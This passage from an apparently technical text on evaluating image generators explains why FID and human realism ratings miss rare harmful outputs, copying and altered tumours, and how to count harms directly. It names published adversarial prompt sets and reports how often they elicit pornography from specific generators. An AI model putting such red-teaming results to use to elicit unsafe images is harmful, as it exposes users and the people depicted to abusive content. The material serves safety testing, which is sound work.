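| Generator | Wrong answers | Generated faces taken for real | Real faces taken for generated | FID |
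|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 50.7% | 62.2% | 39.3% | 131.7 |
| ProGAN | 40.3% | 46.2% | 34.4% | 2.5 |
| BEGAN | 10.0% | 6.2% | 13.8% | 67.7 |
| WGAN-GP | 3.8% | 1.7% | 5.9% | 43.6 |

Raters called 62.2% of StyleGAN's faces real, compared with 60.7% of real faces, so by this measure the two were indistinguishable. The images' low resolution probably made the fakes harder to spot. When Zhou and colleagues tested StyleGAN on faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, raters gave wrong answers only 27.6% of the time.

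Across six face generators, the rank correlation between the human score and FID was −0.029, where −1 would mean full agreement. Six generators are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The paper also lists the same KID and precision values for the four GANs on CelebA as on CIFAR-10, so at least one set is probably a copying error, which makes its automated scores less trustworthy than its human ones.

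Zhou and colleagues sampled the large faces with and without truncation, which avoids unusual random inputs and so gives more typical but less varied pictures. Truncation raised the share of wrong answers from 19.0% to 27.6% but worsened FID from 4.4 to 13.8. Both scores can be right, because FID reflects the loss of variety, while raters who judge one face at a time have little chance of noticing it.

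### A larger study of 41 generators

Stein and colleagues' comparison of feature extractors also included a human experiment based on HYPE. More than 1,000 paid participants gave about 207,000 responses on 41 generators trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, bedroom photographs or faces. They saw one image at a time and decided whether it was real or fake.

Diffusion models misled people most often in three of the four collections and about as often as GANs in the fourth, the faces. But GANs often had the better FID. This study tested far more generators than HYPE did, so it is stronger evidence that FID can rank generators wrongly on realism. Differences in variety do not explain the disagreement between FID and human judgments.

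The experiment is much less informative about rare outputs. It collected about 5,000 responses per generator. If half of them concerned generated images, a type of harmful output that makes up 1 in 10,000 generated images would be expected to appear 0.25 times per generator, so most tests would not include one. Stein and colleagues intended the experiment to measure realism, not diversity or copying.

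### How the wording and the raters change the result

Many human evaluations are less careful than these. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, reviewed 37 papers and found human evaluations in 20. Four of the 20 gave the number of ratings per image, and none reported how well the raters agreed. Many used fewer than 100 images per generator, but Otani and colleagues needed more than 500 to get a stable ranking in their own experiment.

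Otani and colleagues tried two questionnaires on 100 images from Stable Diffusion and 100 real photographs, each with a caption. One asked about general quality, while the other asked whether the image looked AI-generated or real and gave each answer a precise label. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters agree completely and 0 if they agree no more than by chance. The questionnaire with precise labels raised alpha from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism and from 0.07 to 0.26 for how well the image matched its caption.

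The choice of raters mattered too. Otani and colleagues recruited several groups on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and gave each group the same questionnaire. Raters scored realism from 1 to 5.

| Requirements, besides being an adult | Realism, generated | Realism, real | Agreement on realism | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 3.81 | 4.78 | 0.11 | 12 seconds |
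| Experience and an English-speaking country | 2.83 | 4.43 | 0.39 | 16 seconds |
| Amazon's "Master" status for good work | 2.65 | 4.58 | 0.53 | 25 seconds |

The gap between real and generated images was 0.97 for the first group and 1.93 for the last. The researchers suggest that the first group paid less attention. A tester who used only that group would have found Stable Diffusion's images much closer to photographs.

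Difficult prompts also reduced agreement. With the best-performing raters, agreement was 0.41 for images made from COCO captions but 0.13 for DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts with long texts, rare words and misspellings. Raters may therefore be least reliable on unusual prompts, where a generator that seems safe on ordinary requests is more likely to produce harmful images.

### Preference arenas

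In 2025 and 2026, public rankings of image generators often came from preference arenas, such as those of LMArena and Artificial Analysis. Visitors to these websites see two images that different generators made from the same prompt. They vote for the better one without knowing which generator made it. The site turns the votes into ratings, usually with a formula like

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)),

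where R_A and R_B are the ratings of the two generators. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the votes.

People find it easier to choose between two images than to score each one, and their answers tend to be more consistent. But Otani and colleagues point out that an image can win because it is good or because the other one is poor. If both images show the same harmful stereotype, one still wins, and neither generator's rating shows the problem.

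A harmful image need not lose. If harmful images make up a share ε of a generator's output and win a share w of their comparisons, while its other images win half, the generator wins

½ + ε(w − ½)

of all comparisons. If voters like the harmful images more than the alternatives, w is above ½ and the harm raises the rating. If voters always reject them, the generator loses about 347ε rating points, which is 3.5 points for a share of 1% and 0.035 for 1 in 10,000.

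### Derivation: the limit for an ideal observer

Better raters can't remove the problem of rarity. Suppose a generator is perfect except for a share ε of harmful outputs, which never occur among real images. An ideal observer, who knows exactly which images can be real, sees one real and one generated image and must pick the generated one.

1. With probability ε, the generated image is harmful. The observer recognises it and is certain to be right.
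2. With probability 1 − ε, both images come from the same distribution, so the observer can only guess and is right half the time.
3. The total probability of a correct answer is ε + (1 − ε)/2 = (1 + ε)/2.

The limit is the same for judging single images if half of them are real. The best strategy is to call every image real unless it could not be real. This is correct for all the real images and a share ε of the generated ones, so the average accuracy is (1 + ε)/2.

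If 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, the ideal observer is right 50.005% of the time. If 100 such observers each see 300 pairs, with a different generated image in every pair, together they see three harmful outputs on average, with a 5% chance of seeing none. Being certain about three pairs instead of guessing adds an average of 1.5 correct answers to the 15,000 expected from guessing, while chance typically changes the total by about 87.

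The table gives the number of judgements, 4/ε², needed for the effect on accuracy to reach two standard deviations. The same number applies to votes in an arena where harmful images always lose. The last column assumes that someone checks each output separately and recognises every harmful one.

| Harmful share | Ideal observer's accuracy | Judgements or votes needed | Separate checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
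|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50.5% | 40,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.05% | 4 million | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50.005% | 400 million | 30,000 |

The last two columns differ because of averaging. Observers are certain about the harmful outputs, but a certain answer and a lucky guess count equally toward accuracy. If observers could mark the answers they were sure of, three marks in 30,000 pairs would be enough to reveal the problem.

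In HYPE, the 95% interval for observers' error rate on StyleGAN's small faces ran from 48.2% to 53.1%, or about 2.5 percentage points either way. Even for an ideal observer, harmful outputs would have to make up about 5% of an otherwise perfect generator's output to change the error rate by that much.

Showing participants sets of images instead of single images increases the chance that they see a harmful one. Stein and colleagues criticise an experiment of this kind because a single image can decide a participant's judgement of the whole set. This is a fair objection when the aim is to measure average realism, but it would be an advantage in a search for rare harm. If 1 in 10,000 generated images is harmful, an ideal observer's accuracy rises from 50.005% with single images to about 50.5% when comparing a set of 100 generated images with a set of 100 real ones. People would have to inspect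 all the images carefully to do as well.

### What the question leaves out

The ideal observer recognises harmful outputs because they never occur among real images. But many harmful images could pass for photographs, and a rater asked to judge realism should call those images real. In HYPE, a convincing picture of a beating would therefore improve the generator's score.

Otani and colleagues did not know what the generated images would show, so they used only adult raters who had agreed to work with potentially offensive content. But their questionnaire asked only about realism and the match with the caption. An offensive image that looked real and matched its caption would get the highest rating on both, and raters had no question where they could report that it disturbed them.

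Judging images one at a time also doesn't reveal copying. HYPE takes its real images from the training data, so a generator that returned random training photographs would score the same 50% as a perfect one. Stein and colleagues found copied training images, particularly in the outputs of generators trained on CIFAR-10, but they did so by comparing outputs directly with the training data.

Missing content is detectable in principle. Consider a generator that is perfect except that it leaves out content found in a share m of the real images. An observer who knows what is missing can judge whether an image is real or generated with accuracy (1 + m)/2 when both are equally likely, because any image with that content must be real. If the generator leaves out dog breeds that make up half of the real images, the accuracy would be 75%. In practice, raters normally don't know what a generator leaves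 out.

### Asking people about harm

All these experiments asked people about realism or preference, so their failure to detect harm is weak evidence of what people could detect if asked about it. A reviewer who knows a hateful symbol can recognise it at once, even if it barely changes the features that FID uses. The reviewer can do this from a single image, without a reference set, however realistic the image is.

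The results above suggest that reviewers in such a check should be able to look directly at every part of the image for as long as they need, since distortions away from the centre of gaze can go unnoticed. Asking precise questions, such as whether the image shows an injured person, will probably produce better agreement than asking whether it is harmful. The tester should also count the images reviewers flag instead of averaging reviewers' scores.

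In Otani and colleagues' main experiment, raters took a median of 18 seconds per task and earned $0.05 for it. At that rate, reviewing 30,000 outputs once each would take roughly 150 hours and cost roughly $1,500 in wages. If 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful output. If 1 in a million is harmful, the same chance requires 3 million outputs, which would take roughly 15,000 hours and $150,000 to review. A later section covers how people label harm and how testers can reduce the number of outputs they need.

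Reviewers can't detect some harms from the image alone. They can't tell whether a portrait shows a real person who never agreed to it, or whether a convincing photograph of a riot shows an event that never happened. To judge such cases, they also need information about the people or events shown.

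## Studies in which specific content changed and the metric did not

In the experiment mentioned in the first section, Friedrich and colleagues trained the same model on seven sets of pictures to test directly whether a generator's harmful output can change while its FID stays the same. Other researchers have made similar comparisons with copied photographs, altered tumours and generators with a concept removed. The metrics missed these changes for different reasons, most of them among the four in the first section.

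### One model, seven training sets

The starting collection held 7.94 million computer-generated pictures with captions. LlavaGuard, a classifier that covers nine categories of harm such as violence, nudity and self-harm, flagged 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe. The researchers removed these pictures from one training set and repeated some of them in two others to raise the unsafe share to 5% and 9.6%. They also made smaller sets of 1 million and 100,000 pictures.

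Each finished model generated one image for each of 10,000 test prompts, of which 9,000 were adversarial prompts meant to elicit one of the nine kinds of harm and 1,000 were safe. The main FID compares COCO photographs with 30,000 images that each model generated from COCO captions. The last column gives a second FID, for the 10,000 test images.

| Training pictures | Unsafe share in training | Unsafe outputs on test prompts | FID, COCO captions | FID, test prompts |
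|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0% | 16.6% | 28.1 | 40.4 |
| 8 million | 1.2% | 20.6% | 27.9 | 40.3 |
| 8 million | 5% | 25.5% | 28.0 | 41.5 |
| 8 million | 9.6% | 26.4% | 27.7 | 42.8 |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% | 26.3 | 39.6 |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% | 26.8 | 40.5 |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 26.5 | 44.0 |

Across the four large training sets, the share of unsafe outputs rose by almost ten percentage points, while the FID on COCO captions stayed between 27.7 and 28.1. The model with the cleanest training data had the worst FID of all seven models. The rank correlation between the share of unsafe outputs and this FID was −0.29, so less safe models had a slight tendency to get better FIDs, but seven models are too few to establish a trend.

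The difference in harm is well supported. Three other classifiers gave quite different absolute rates, but each also found the fewest unsafe outputs from the large model with clean data, more at 1.2% and still more at 5%. A second training run with a different random seed reproduced the rates at 0%, 1.2% and 9.6% to within 0.4 points. Another check, which used 25 combinations of random seeds for each of two models, is harder to trust because the first row and first column contain the same five numbers in both of its tables, probably due to a copying error.

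FID also barely changed when a different text encoder made a model's outputs safer. Friedrich and colleagues replaced the model's text encoder, first with CLIP and then with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe concepts. With clean training data, 14.7% of outputs were unsafe with CLIP and 9.6% with SafeCLIP. The FID on COCO captions was 29.2 with CLIP and 29.0 with SafeCLIP.

### The captions never asked for harm

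COCO captions describe everyday scenes, and the models hardly differed in safety on prompts of that kind. On the 1,000 safe test prompts, LlavaGuard flagged 12 pictures from the large model trained on clean data and 5 from the large model trained on data that was 9.6% unsafe, which is not a meaningful gap. On the whole test set, the same classifier found a gap of almost ten points. FID's failure here is weak evidence about its formula, because the unsafe pictures were never in its sample and even a perfect detector of harm would have missed them.

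Mixing a few adversarial prompts into an ordinary sample may not reveal that one model produces more unsafe images than another. Suppose LlavaGuard flags 1% of outputs under safe prompts for both models, and 18.3% and 29.2% under adversarial ones, as it did for the large models with 0% and 9.6% unsafe data. If one request in 100 is adversarial, the overall rates are 1.17% and 1.28%, or 117 and 128 flagged images in 10,000 outputs per model. The difference of 11 is smaller than the typical chance variation of about 16. To measure how models respond to adversarial prompts, a tester has to sample those prompts and report their results separately, as Friedrich and colleagues did.

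The result also depends on which adversarial prompts the tester chooses. In *InGuard*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran several published prompt sets on the same five generators and counted the pictures that an automated judge labelled pornographic. The table gives the results for two of the generators.

| Prompt set | Origin of the prompts | FLUX.2-klein | HunyuanImage-2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | Optimised against older generators | 1.2% | 25.5% |
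| I2P | Collected from real users | 3.2% | 12.8% |
| Six-CD | Kept only if they usually gave unsafe pictures | 11.2% | 55.3% |
| RevGen | Written by a model from real images | 30.5% | 76.9% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Optimised against older generators | 52.8% | 60.3% |

For the same kind of harm, FLUX.2-klein's highest rate is more than 40 times its lowest. A tester who used only the MMA-Diffusion prompts might have concluded that FLUX.2-klein rarely produces pornography. RevGen is the researchers' own set, so its high rates may partly reflect how they chose and labelled the prompts.

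Even a well-chosen prompt may need several attempts to produce an unsafe picture. Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 of their test prompts 16 times each on a model trained on clean data. 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe picture, and 2% produced one every time. The remaining prompts, about 40%, did so on only some attempts, so a test with one picture per prompt would miss some of them.

### FID on the adversarial outputs

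The last column of the first table comes closest to a counterexample, because the unsafe pictures were in the sample. Among the large models, FID rose from 40.4 with clean data to 42.8 with 9.6% unsafe data. Among the models trained on a million pictures, it rose from 39.6 to 40.5 as the unsafe share grew from 1.2% to 9.6%. A related distance based on DINO features also rose, from 33.1 to 37.8 for the large models and from 34.0 to 37.5 for the models trained on a million pictures.

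These increases are evidence that a distribution-level metric can respond to harmful content when the prompts elicit it and it makes up a quarter of the output, but they would be of little use as a warning. The large model with clean data had an FID of 40.4 and the million-picture model with 9.6% unsafe data had an FID of 40.5, yet the second produced about 960 more unsafe pictures in 10,000. The model trained on 100,000 pictures had the highest FID, although its unsafe share was in the middle of the range. Its DINO distance was 71.1, about twice as high as any other, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to a loss of variety. Across all seven models, unsafe outputs have a rank correlation of 0.61 with FID and 0.75 with the DINO distance, but with so few models either correlation could be due to chance.

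The sample size is another reason for caution. Chen's real-versus-real scores imply a baseline FID of about 5 at 10,000 images. Chong and Forsyth showed that this small-sample bias differs between generators, so part of the 2.4 increase could be bias. Friedrich and colleagues consider a kernel distance more reliable than FID at this size, and KID, a kernel distance, rose only from 11.7 to 12.0. They also don't state which reference set they used, so it is hard to tell which images the models' outputs became less similar to.

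### Better pictures can contain more harm

Two other scores for the same test pictures moved in the opposite direction from FID. As the unsafe share of the large training sets rose from 0% to 9.6%, ImageReward improved from −1.013 to −0.988, and the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, from 0.250 to 0.256. These small improvements make sense because most of the prompts asked for something unsafe, so a model that drew it matched the request better.

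Extra training for quality had a larger effect on safety. The researchers continued training each model on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labeled safe. This raised the share of unsafe outputs for every model, including from 16.6% to 25.3% for the large model trained on clean data. The extra training may have made the models better at drawing whatever the prompt described, an explanation the researchers offer but don't test.

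Comparisons between generators give similar results. Friedrich and colleagues also tested 17 openly available generators released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the share of unsafe outputs rose by about six percentage points a year. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, compared eight generators on 6,432 prompts for 14 kinds of risky content, including drugs, theft, logos and political figures. They generated two images per prompt and counted the prompt if at least one showed the risky content. Calculated from their figures, the rank correlation between a generator's general capability and its average risk is 0.81.

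That correlation is probably too high. To make sure that the prompts worked, Zhang and colleagues discarded those that failed to produce the intended content in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, so the test omits any content that older generators could produce but these two could not. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest average risk, 92%, which fits this selection. Still, both studies suggest that a developer who selects generators by picture quality shouldn't expect safety to improve too.

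### Flagged pictures under harmless prompts

Friedrich and colleagues treat the 1% of pictures flagged under safe prompts as classifier noise. Wang and colleagues, who provide newer figures on the same question, generated one picture for each of their 10,000 RevGen prompts with each of the five generators. They then used Qwen3.7-Plus, a model that interprets text and images, to check the pictures for three kinds of content.

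| Prompts that did not call for | Number of prompts | Pictures that showed it anyway, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 7,600 | 0.12% to 0.53% |
| Gore | 7,896 | 0.42% to 3.20% |
| Any of five protected cartoon characters | 7,501 | 0.03% to 0.07% |

Across the five generators, these rates would correspond to between 15 and 1,600 flagged pictures in a sample of 50,000. At the lower end, the harmful share would be too small for FID to detect, even if the pictures had unusual features. At the upper end, it might be detectable if no other difference hid it.

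The true rates could be much lower. Wang and colleagues warn that they did not measure the judge's false alarms independently. When they checked about 1,000 labelled pictures by hand, more than 98% of the labels were correct, but an error rate of 1% or 2% could explain most of the table. Some prompts in the group without gore also asked for fighting or for someone being threatened with a weapon, and the judge counted any visible blood as gore. The table therefore gives a rough idea of how often unrequested content might appear, and the rates for ordinary users could be quite different.

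### Copied training images

A generator sometimes reproduces a picture from its training data almost exactly, which can be harmful if the picture is private or belongs to someone else. FID doesn't penalise these copies because it measures how close the generated images are to the reference set, and a copy is as close as an image can be.

The effect is easy to calculate for two sets of N real images that have a share c of their images in common. The shared images cancel out when the tester subtracts one mean from the other, so only the remaining (1 − c)N images in each set contribute chance differences. For a feature with variance σ², the average squared difference between the means is therefore

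2σ²(1 − c)/N,

compared with 2σ²/N for two separate sets. If 45% of the images are copies from the reference set, this part of the baseline falls by 45%.

In *Metrics that Matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) replaced between 5% and 45% of a set of real brain scans with exact copies of training images. FID and KID improved as the share of copies grew. Repeating images within the set, which simulates a generator that keeps producing the same scan, changed most metrics very little.

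Stein and colleagues tested three metrics designed to detect copying. One, the C_T score, measures whether generated images lie closer to the training images than other real images do. Another, AuthPct, counts a generated image as a copy if it lies closer to a training image than that training image's nearest neighbour in the training set does. Both scores were affected more by picture quality and loss of variety than by copying. This makes sense because a generator that produces only typical pictures will produce images close to many training images without copying any.

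The third metric, FLS-POG, comes from the feature likelihood score, a proposed alternative to FID that also accounts for copying. FLS-POG places a normal distribution around the features of each generated image and counts how many of these distributions fit the training images better than held-out images. Stein and colleagues found that it correlated poorly with their own estimates of the share of copied images.

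Stein and colleagues instead recommend a calibrated distance between pixels, which divides the distance from a generated image to its nearest training image by the average distance to a group of near neighbours. A picture of a clear sky is close to many photographs, so its ratio is near one. A copy is much closer to one photograph than to any other, so its ratio is much lower. The method identified copies reliably, but its threshold has to be tuned for each dataset. Using this method, they concluded that the generators with the best DINOv2 scores were not memorising their training data, except on CIFAR-10. A generator can therefore score well whether or not it copies.

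Some researchers now keep the two questions apart from the start. *Capacity Control is an Effective Memorization Mitigation Mechanism in Text-Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024) uses FID, with features from a network trained on chest X-rays, only to measure quality. It measures copying in three other ways:

- the average distance from each generated image to the nearest training image;
- an attack that Carlini and colleagues published in 2023, which generates many images from the same prompt and identifies those that reproduce training images;
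- the size of the difference between the generator's noise predictions with the prompt and without it.

The attack by Carlini and colleagues shows that whether a test finds a reproduced photograph also depends on the choice of prompts. A generator may reproduce a photograph only when the prompt resembles that photograph's caption, and a general sample of prompts is unlikely to include one that does.

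### Scans with the wrong tumours

Medical researchers use generators to translate one kind of scan into another, for example to show how a brain would look with a different MRI setting. The result should look like a real scan of the second kind and keep the patient's anatomy. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018), Cohen, Luck and Honari reported that their networks added tumours to healthy brains when tumours were more common among the target scans than among the original ones, and removed real tumours when they were less common.

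A distribution-level metric would encourage this. Suppose half of the original scans show a tumour, but only a tenth of the reference scans do. An accurate translator keeps all the tumours, so half of its outputs show one. A translator that erases four out of five tumours gets the better score, because a tenth of its outputs show one, as in the reference scans.

A translator can add or remove tumours undetected even when the same proportion of scans in both sets show tumours. If that proportion is half, the translator could remove the tumour from every sick patient's scan and add one to every healthy patient's. Half of its outputs would still show tumours, and they could have exactly the same distribution as the reference scans. Every distribution-level metric would then give a perfect score, even with unlimited images and perfect features, although every patient's scan would be wrong. This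 error is separate from the four ways of missing an output in the first section, and it goes undetected because the metric compares two sets of images without using information about which input produced which output.

Deo and colleagues made smaller changes to tumours in real MRI scans, either blurring their edges or altering the pattern of brightness inside them, at three strengths. FID, KID, precision, recall and nearly all the other metrics they tried hardly changed. They also ran a program that outlines tumours and estimated its accuracy with the Dice score, which measures the overlap between two outlines and is 1 if they agree completely. The estimate fell from 0.948 to 0.845 with the strongest blurring and to 0.881 with the strongest change in brightness. A separate network predicted these scores from the scans and outlines, so they are less certain than scores from a direct comparison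 with experts' outlines.

The small size of the altered area may explain part of the result. If a tumour's edge affects four of the 64 positions over which Inception averages each feature, the average changes by one sixteenth as much as it would if the whole image changed in the same way. If this happened in every image, the shift would contribute 1/256 as much to the part of FID that compares means. But averaging can't be the only reason, because a version of FID that keeps information about position also failed to detect the changes. Inception was trained on everyday photographs, so its features may respond only weakly to a tumour's edge.

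FID and KID did detect a change that affected the whole brain. Deo and colleagues made grey matter slightly brighter and white matter slightly darker, which created a contrast that doesn't occur in real scans of this type. The change did not affect the performance of a program that traces blood vessels, which had an estimated Dice score of 0.908, compared with 0.907 before. FID can therefore respond to invented content, and a practical test can miss a change that a distribution-level metric detects.

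FID even improved when the researchers removed the patients who lacked a small artery at the base of the brain. Their scans made up a fifth of the vessel scans and showed the rarest anatomy in the set. Recall was a better indicator that this group was missing. Chen found that FID was good at detecting missing classes, but those classes, such as animals and vehicles, differ much more than brains with and without one small artery.

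This study's results for some less common metrics call for caution. For example, Deo and colleagues describe FD∞ as a worst-case distance between two distributions, but the name usually refers to Chong and Forsyth's estimate of what FID would be with unlimited images. This doesn't affect the findings for FID itself.

### Removing a concept from a generator

Developers can also alter a trained image generator so that it no longer produces certain content, such as nudity or a protected cartoon character. Zhang and colleagues tested nine such methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured removal by the share of risky prompts that still produced the content, and used FID and the CLIP score to measure any loss of quality in other images.

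The quality scores barely reflected whether content had been removed. For cartoon characters, 82.6% of the risky prompts worked on the unmodified generator, which had a CLIP score of 30.97. The score was almost as high after applying two removal methods, SPEED (30.52) and TRCE (30.40). But 85.4% of the risky prompts still worked after SPEED, slightly more than before, compared with 15.7% after TRCE.

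FID could vary widely even when the removal was similar. For political figures, SPEED cut the share of working prompts from 91.4% to 20.1%, with an FID of 11.17, and a method called UCE cut it to 23.9%, with an FID of 29.60. The changes in FID in these tests measured the side effects of removing the content. For cartoon characters, a method called MACE cut the share to 28.1% and had an FID of 41.94. Someone who didn't know that the generator had become much safer might take that score as a sign of a serious fault.

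Zhang and colleagues give no FID for the unmodified generator, apparently because its pictures serve as the reference. If so, a method that changes nothing would have a true FID of zero. A method that removed the concept completely and left all other pictures unchanged would also score zero, as long as the prompts for FID don't mention the concept. FID alone could not distinguish these two methods, so the separate test of removal is essential.

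Wang and colleagues evaluate their own safety system, which blocks some requests, adjusts others and stops some pictures before they are finished. For each prompt, they compare the result with the picture the unprotected generator would have made. They report two rates and do not use FID.

1. The safety rate is the share of all requests that end in a safe picture or in no picture.
2. The disturbance rate is the share of harmless requests that the system blocks or whose picture it changes so much that it no longer fits the prompt.

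Neither the safety rate nor the disturbance rate is enough alone, since a system that blocked everything would have 100% on both. Without protection, the five generators had safety rates of 44% to 57% on RevGen. The new system raised these to about 98% or 99% and disturbed 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests. Conventional filters for prompts and finished pictures were about as safe but disturbed 9.3% to 10.6%.

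Both rates count individual outcomes, so harm in 2% of the images lowers the safety rate by two points, even if the features of those images are ordinary. The accuracy of the counts is limited by the automated judge and the prompts. RevGen covers only pornography, gore and five cartoon characters, so a system could get nearly perfect rates on it and still produce hateful images.

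## Measuring the probability of harmful outputs directly

Several of the studies above counted harmful outputs instead of comparing distributions. This direct measurement estimates the harmful share ε in five steps.

1. Define the harm precisely enough that two people would usually label the same image in the same way.
2. Choose the prompt distribution, such as a log of real requests, a set of photo captions or a set of adversarial prompts.
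3. Sample N outputs at random under those prompts.
4. Apply a detector to every output, and find out how often the detector is wrong.
5. Report the rate with an interval, together with the definition, the prompts and the detector.

If N outputs are independent and k of them are harmful, the estimated harmful share is k/N, and its standard error is about √k/N when the share is small. When k is zero, the rule of three gives the upper limit. Images from the same prompt are not independent, however. If there are m images per prompt and the results for any two of them have correlation r, N images give only as much information as N/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. If r is 0.5, 16 images from each of 256 prompts give about as much information as 480 independent images.

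The same details matter when reading a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a model. Suppose a card lists 20 unsafe images from 2,000 attempts with adversarial prompts. The rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 1.5%, and it applies only to those prompts. A reader also needs to know whether the developer counted images before or after a safety filter removed some of them.

### Grok's images on X

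In January 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated how many sexualised images the chatbot Grok had posted on the social network X. The New York Times (2026) reported that the group took a random sample of 20,000 images Grok produced between December 29 and January 8, and identified 101 sexualised images of children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the sample contained 12,995 sexualised images of adults or children, and describes the analysis as AI-assisted. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the group then scaled the results up to the 4.6 million images Grok generated in that period.

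| Content | Number in the sample | Share, with 95% interval | Estimated total, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised, all ages | 12,995 | 65.0% (64.3% to 65.6%) | 3.0 million (2.96 to 3.02 million) |
| Sexualised images of children | 101 | 0.51% (0.41% to 0.61%) | 23,000 (19,000 to 28,000) |

The intervals come from the counts and account only for sampling error. They depend on the size of the sample, and hardly at all on its share of the images, which was less than half a percent.

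Labelling errors could matter much more, especially for the rarer category. If the procedure wrongly labelled 1% of the non-sexualised images as sexualised, the first share would be about a third of a percentage point too high. But if it wrongly put 1 in 400 of the other images in the second category, about 50 of the 101 images counted there would be errors. A person can check 101 images in an afternoon, which would remove most of this uncertainty.

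The prompts came from real users, so the estimate describes what Grok posted in those days. It doesn't predict later rates, because users' requests can change quickly and Engadget reports that X restricted the feature on January 14. The Decoder also reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. That figure covers a narrower category and a shorter period, so the two need not conflict.

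### When most alarms are false

Sexualised images were so common in the Grok sample that an imperfect detector could still estimate their frequency well. This does not hold for rare harms. Suppose a detector flags 95% of harmful images (its true-positive rate) and 1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). The next table shows the results for a million outputs.

| Harmful share | Harmful images flagged | Harmless images flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
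|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 237,500 | 7,500 | 97% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The last column is the detector's precision. With t for the true-positive rate and u for the false-positive rate, it is

precision = εt / (εt + (1 − ε)u).

A tester who checks the detector on outputs from adversarial prompts, where a quarter of outputs may be harmful, would find that 97% of its alarms are correct, but when only 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, over 99% of its alarms are false.

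Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect with financial data. Their detector searched share-index prices for sudden moves that would mark an official economic announcement, and they checked its detections against the true announcement dates. They ran it on three sets of candidate dates. In the first set, every date had an announcement, and none of the detections was false. In the second, 82% of the dates had one, and 9.0% of the detections were false. In the third, about 10% had one, and 81.7% of the detections were false. Averaging the precision in the first two sets would have predicted 95.5% for the third. The actual precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% given by the formula.

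The researchers argue that the two error rates carry over from one set to another even though precision does not. Their counts only partly support this, since the detector caught 90% of the announcements in the first set but about 66% in the third. An image detector's error rates could also vary between sets. Its false-positive rate depends on which harmless pictures the generator makes, so a classifier that mistakes gas masks for harmful content will raise more false alarms under prompts that produce more gas masks.

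Huang and colleagues found that the average price movement after a false detection resembled the movement after a real announcement, because the detector had selected both for the same kind of jump. Similarly, a tester who describes the "typical" harmful output from a set of flagged images may be describing the detector's usual mistakes.

### Correcting the flag rate

The flag rate f is the share of all outputs that the detector flags. It includes the harmful outputs it catches and the harmless ones it gets wrong, so

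f = εt + (1 − ε)u.

Solving for the harmful share gives

ε = (f − u) / (t − u).

In the last row of the table, the detector flags 10,094 images in a million. The correction gives (0.010094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.0001, the correct harmful share. This works only because the false-positive rate, u, is exactly 1%. If the true rate is 1.1% but the tester believes it is 1%, a harmless generator has a flag rate of 1.1%, and the correction gives a harmful share of about 1 in 940. If the true rate is 0.9%, the correction gives a negative share for the same generator.

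The standard error of the corrected estimate shows how the uncertainties combine. If the tester measures u on n_u harmless images and t on n_t harmful ones, its square is approximately

[f(1 − f)/N + (1 − ε)²u(1 − u)/n_u + ε²t(1 − t)/n_t] / (t − u)².

When ε is small, the last term is close to zero, so a rough value of t is good enough. The middle term doesn't shrink with ε or with a larger sample of outputs. Measuring u on 10,000 harmless images gives a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, ten times the share of 1 in 10,000 that the tester wants to estimate. Reducing the error to half of that share would take about 4.5 million images known to be harmless. If those images came from the generator itself, somebody would first have to label them to remove the harmful ones, which would already give the tester an estimate of the harmful share.

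The correction is much less sensitive to errors in u when harms are common. In the study by Friedrich and colleagues, the main classifier flagged 29% of one model's outputs under adversarial prompts. With t = 95%, the corrected share is 30.2% if u is 0.5% and 29.4% if u is 1.5%. Under safe prompts, where the classifier flagged about 1% of outputs, the same range of u gives a corrected share anywhere from zero to about 0.5%.

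For rare harms, reviewing the flagged images, as described earlier, works better than subtracting an estimated number of false alarms. If reviewers confirm k of the flagged images, the estimate is k/(Nt), which does not depend on u. In the example, they would review 10,094 images and confirm about 95, giving a 95% interval for the harmful share of about 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000. The tester still needs a value for t, usually from a collection of known harmful images, but the generator's harmful images may be harder to recognise. Without a reliable t, k/N estimates only the rate of harm that the detector can catch, which is a lower bound on the full rate.

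### Importance sampling

Reviewing solves the problem of false alarms, but the tester still has to generate enough outputs to see the harm. Importance sampling reduces the number needed. The tester samples from a second model that produces the harm more often, then weights each sample to correct for the difference between the two models.

For a fixed prompt, let g(x) be the probability that the original generator produces the output x, and a(x) the probability that the altered one does. D(x) is 1 if x is harmful and 0 otherwise. The harmful share is

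ε = Σ_x g(x)D(x) = Σ_x a(x) · [g(x)/a(x)] · D(x).

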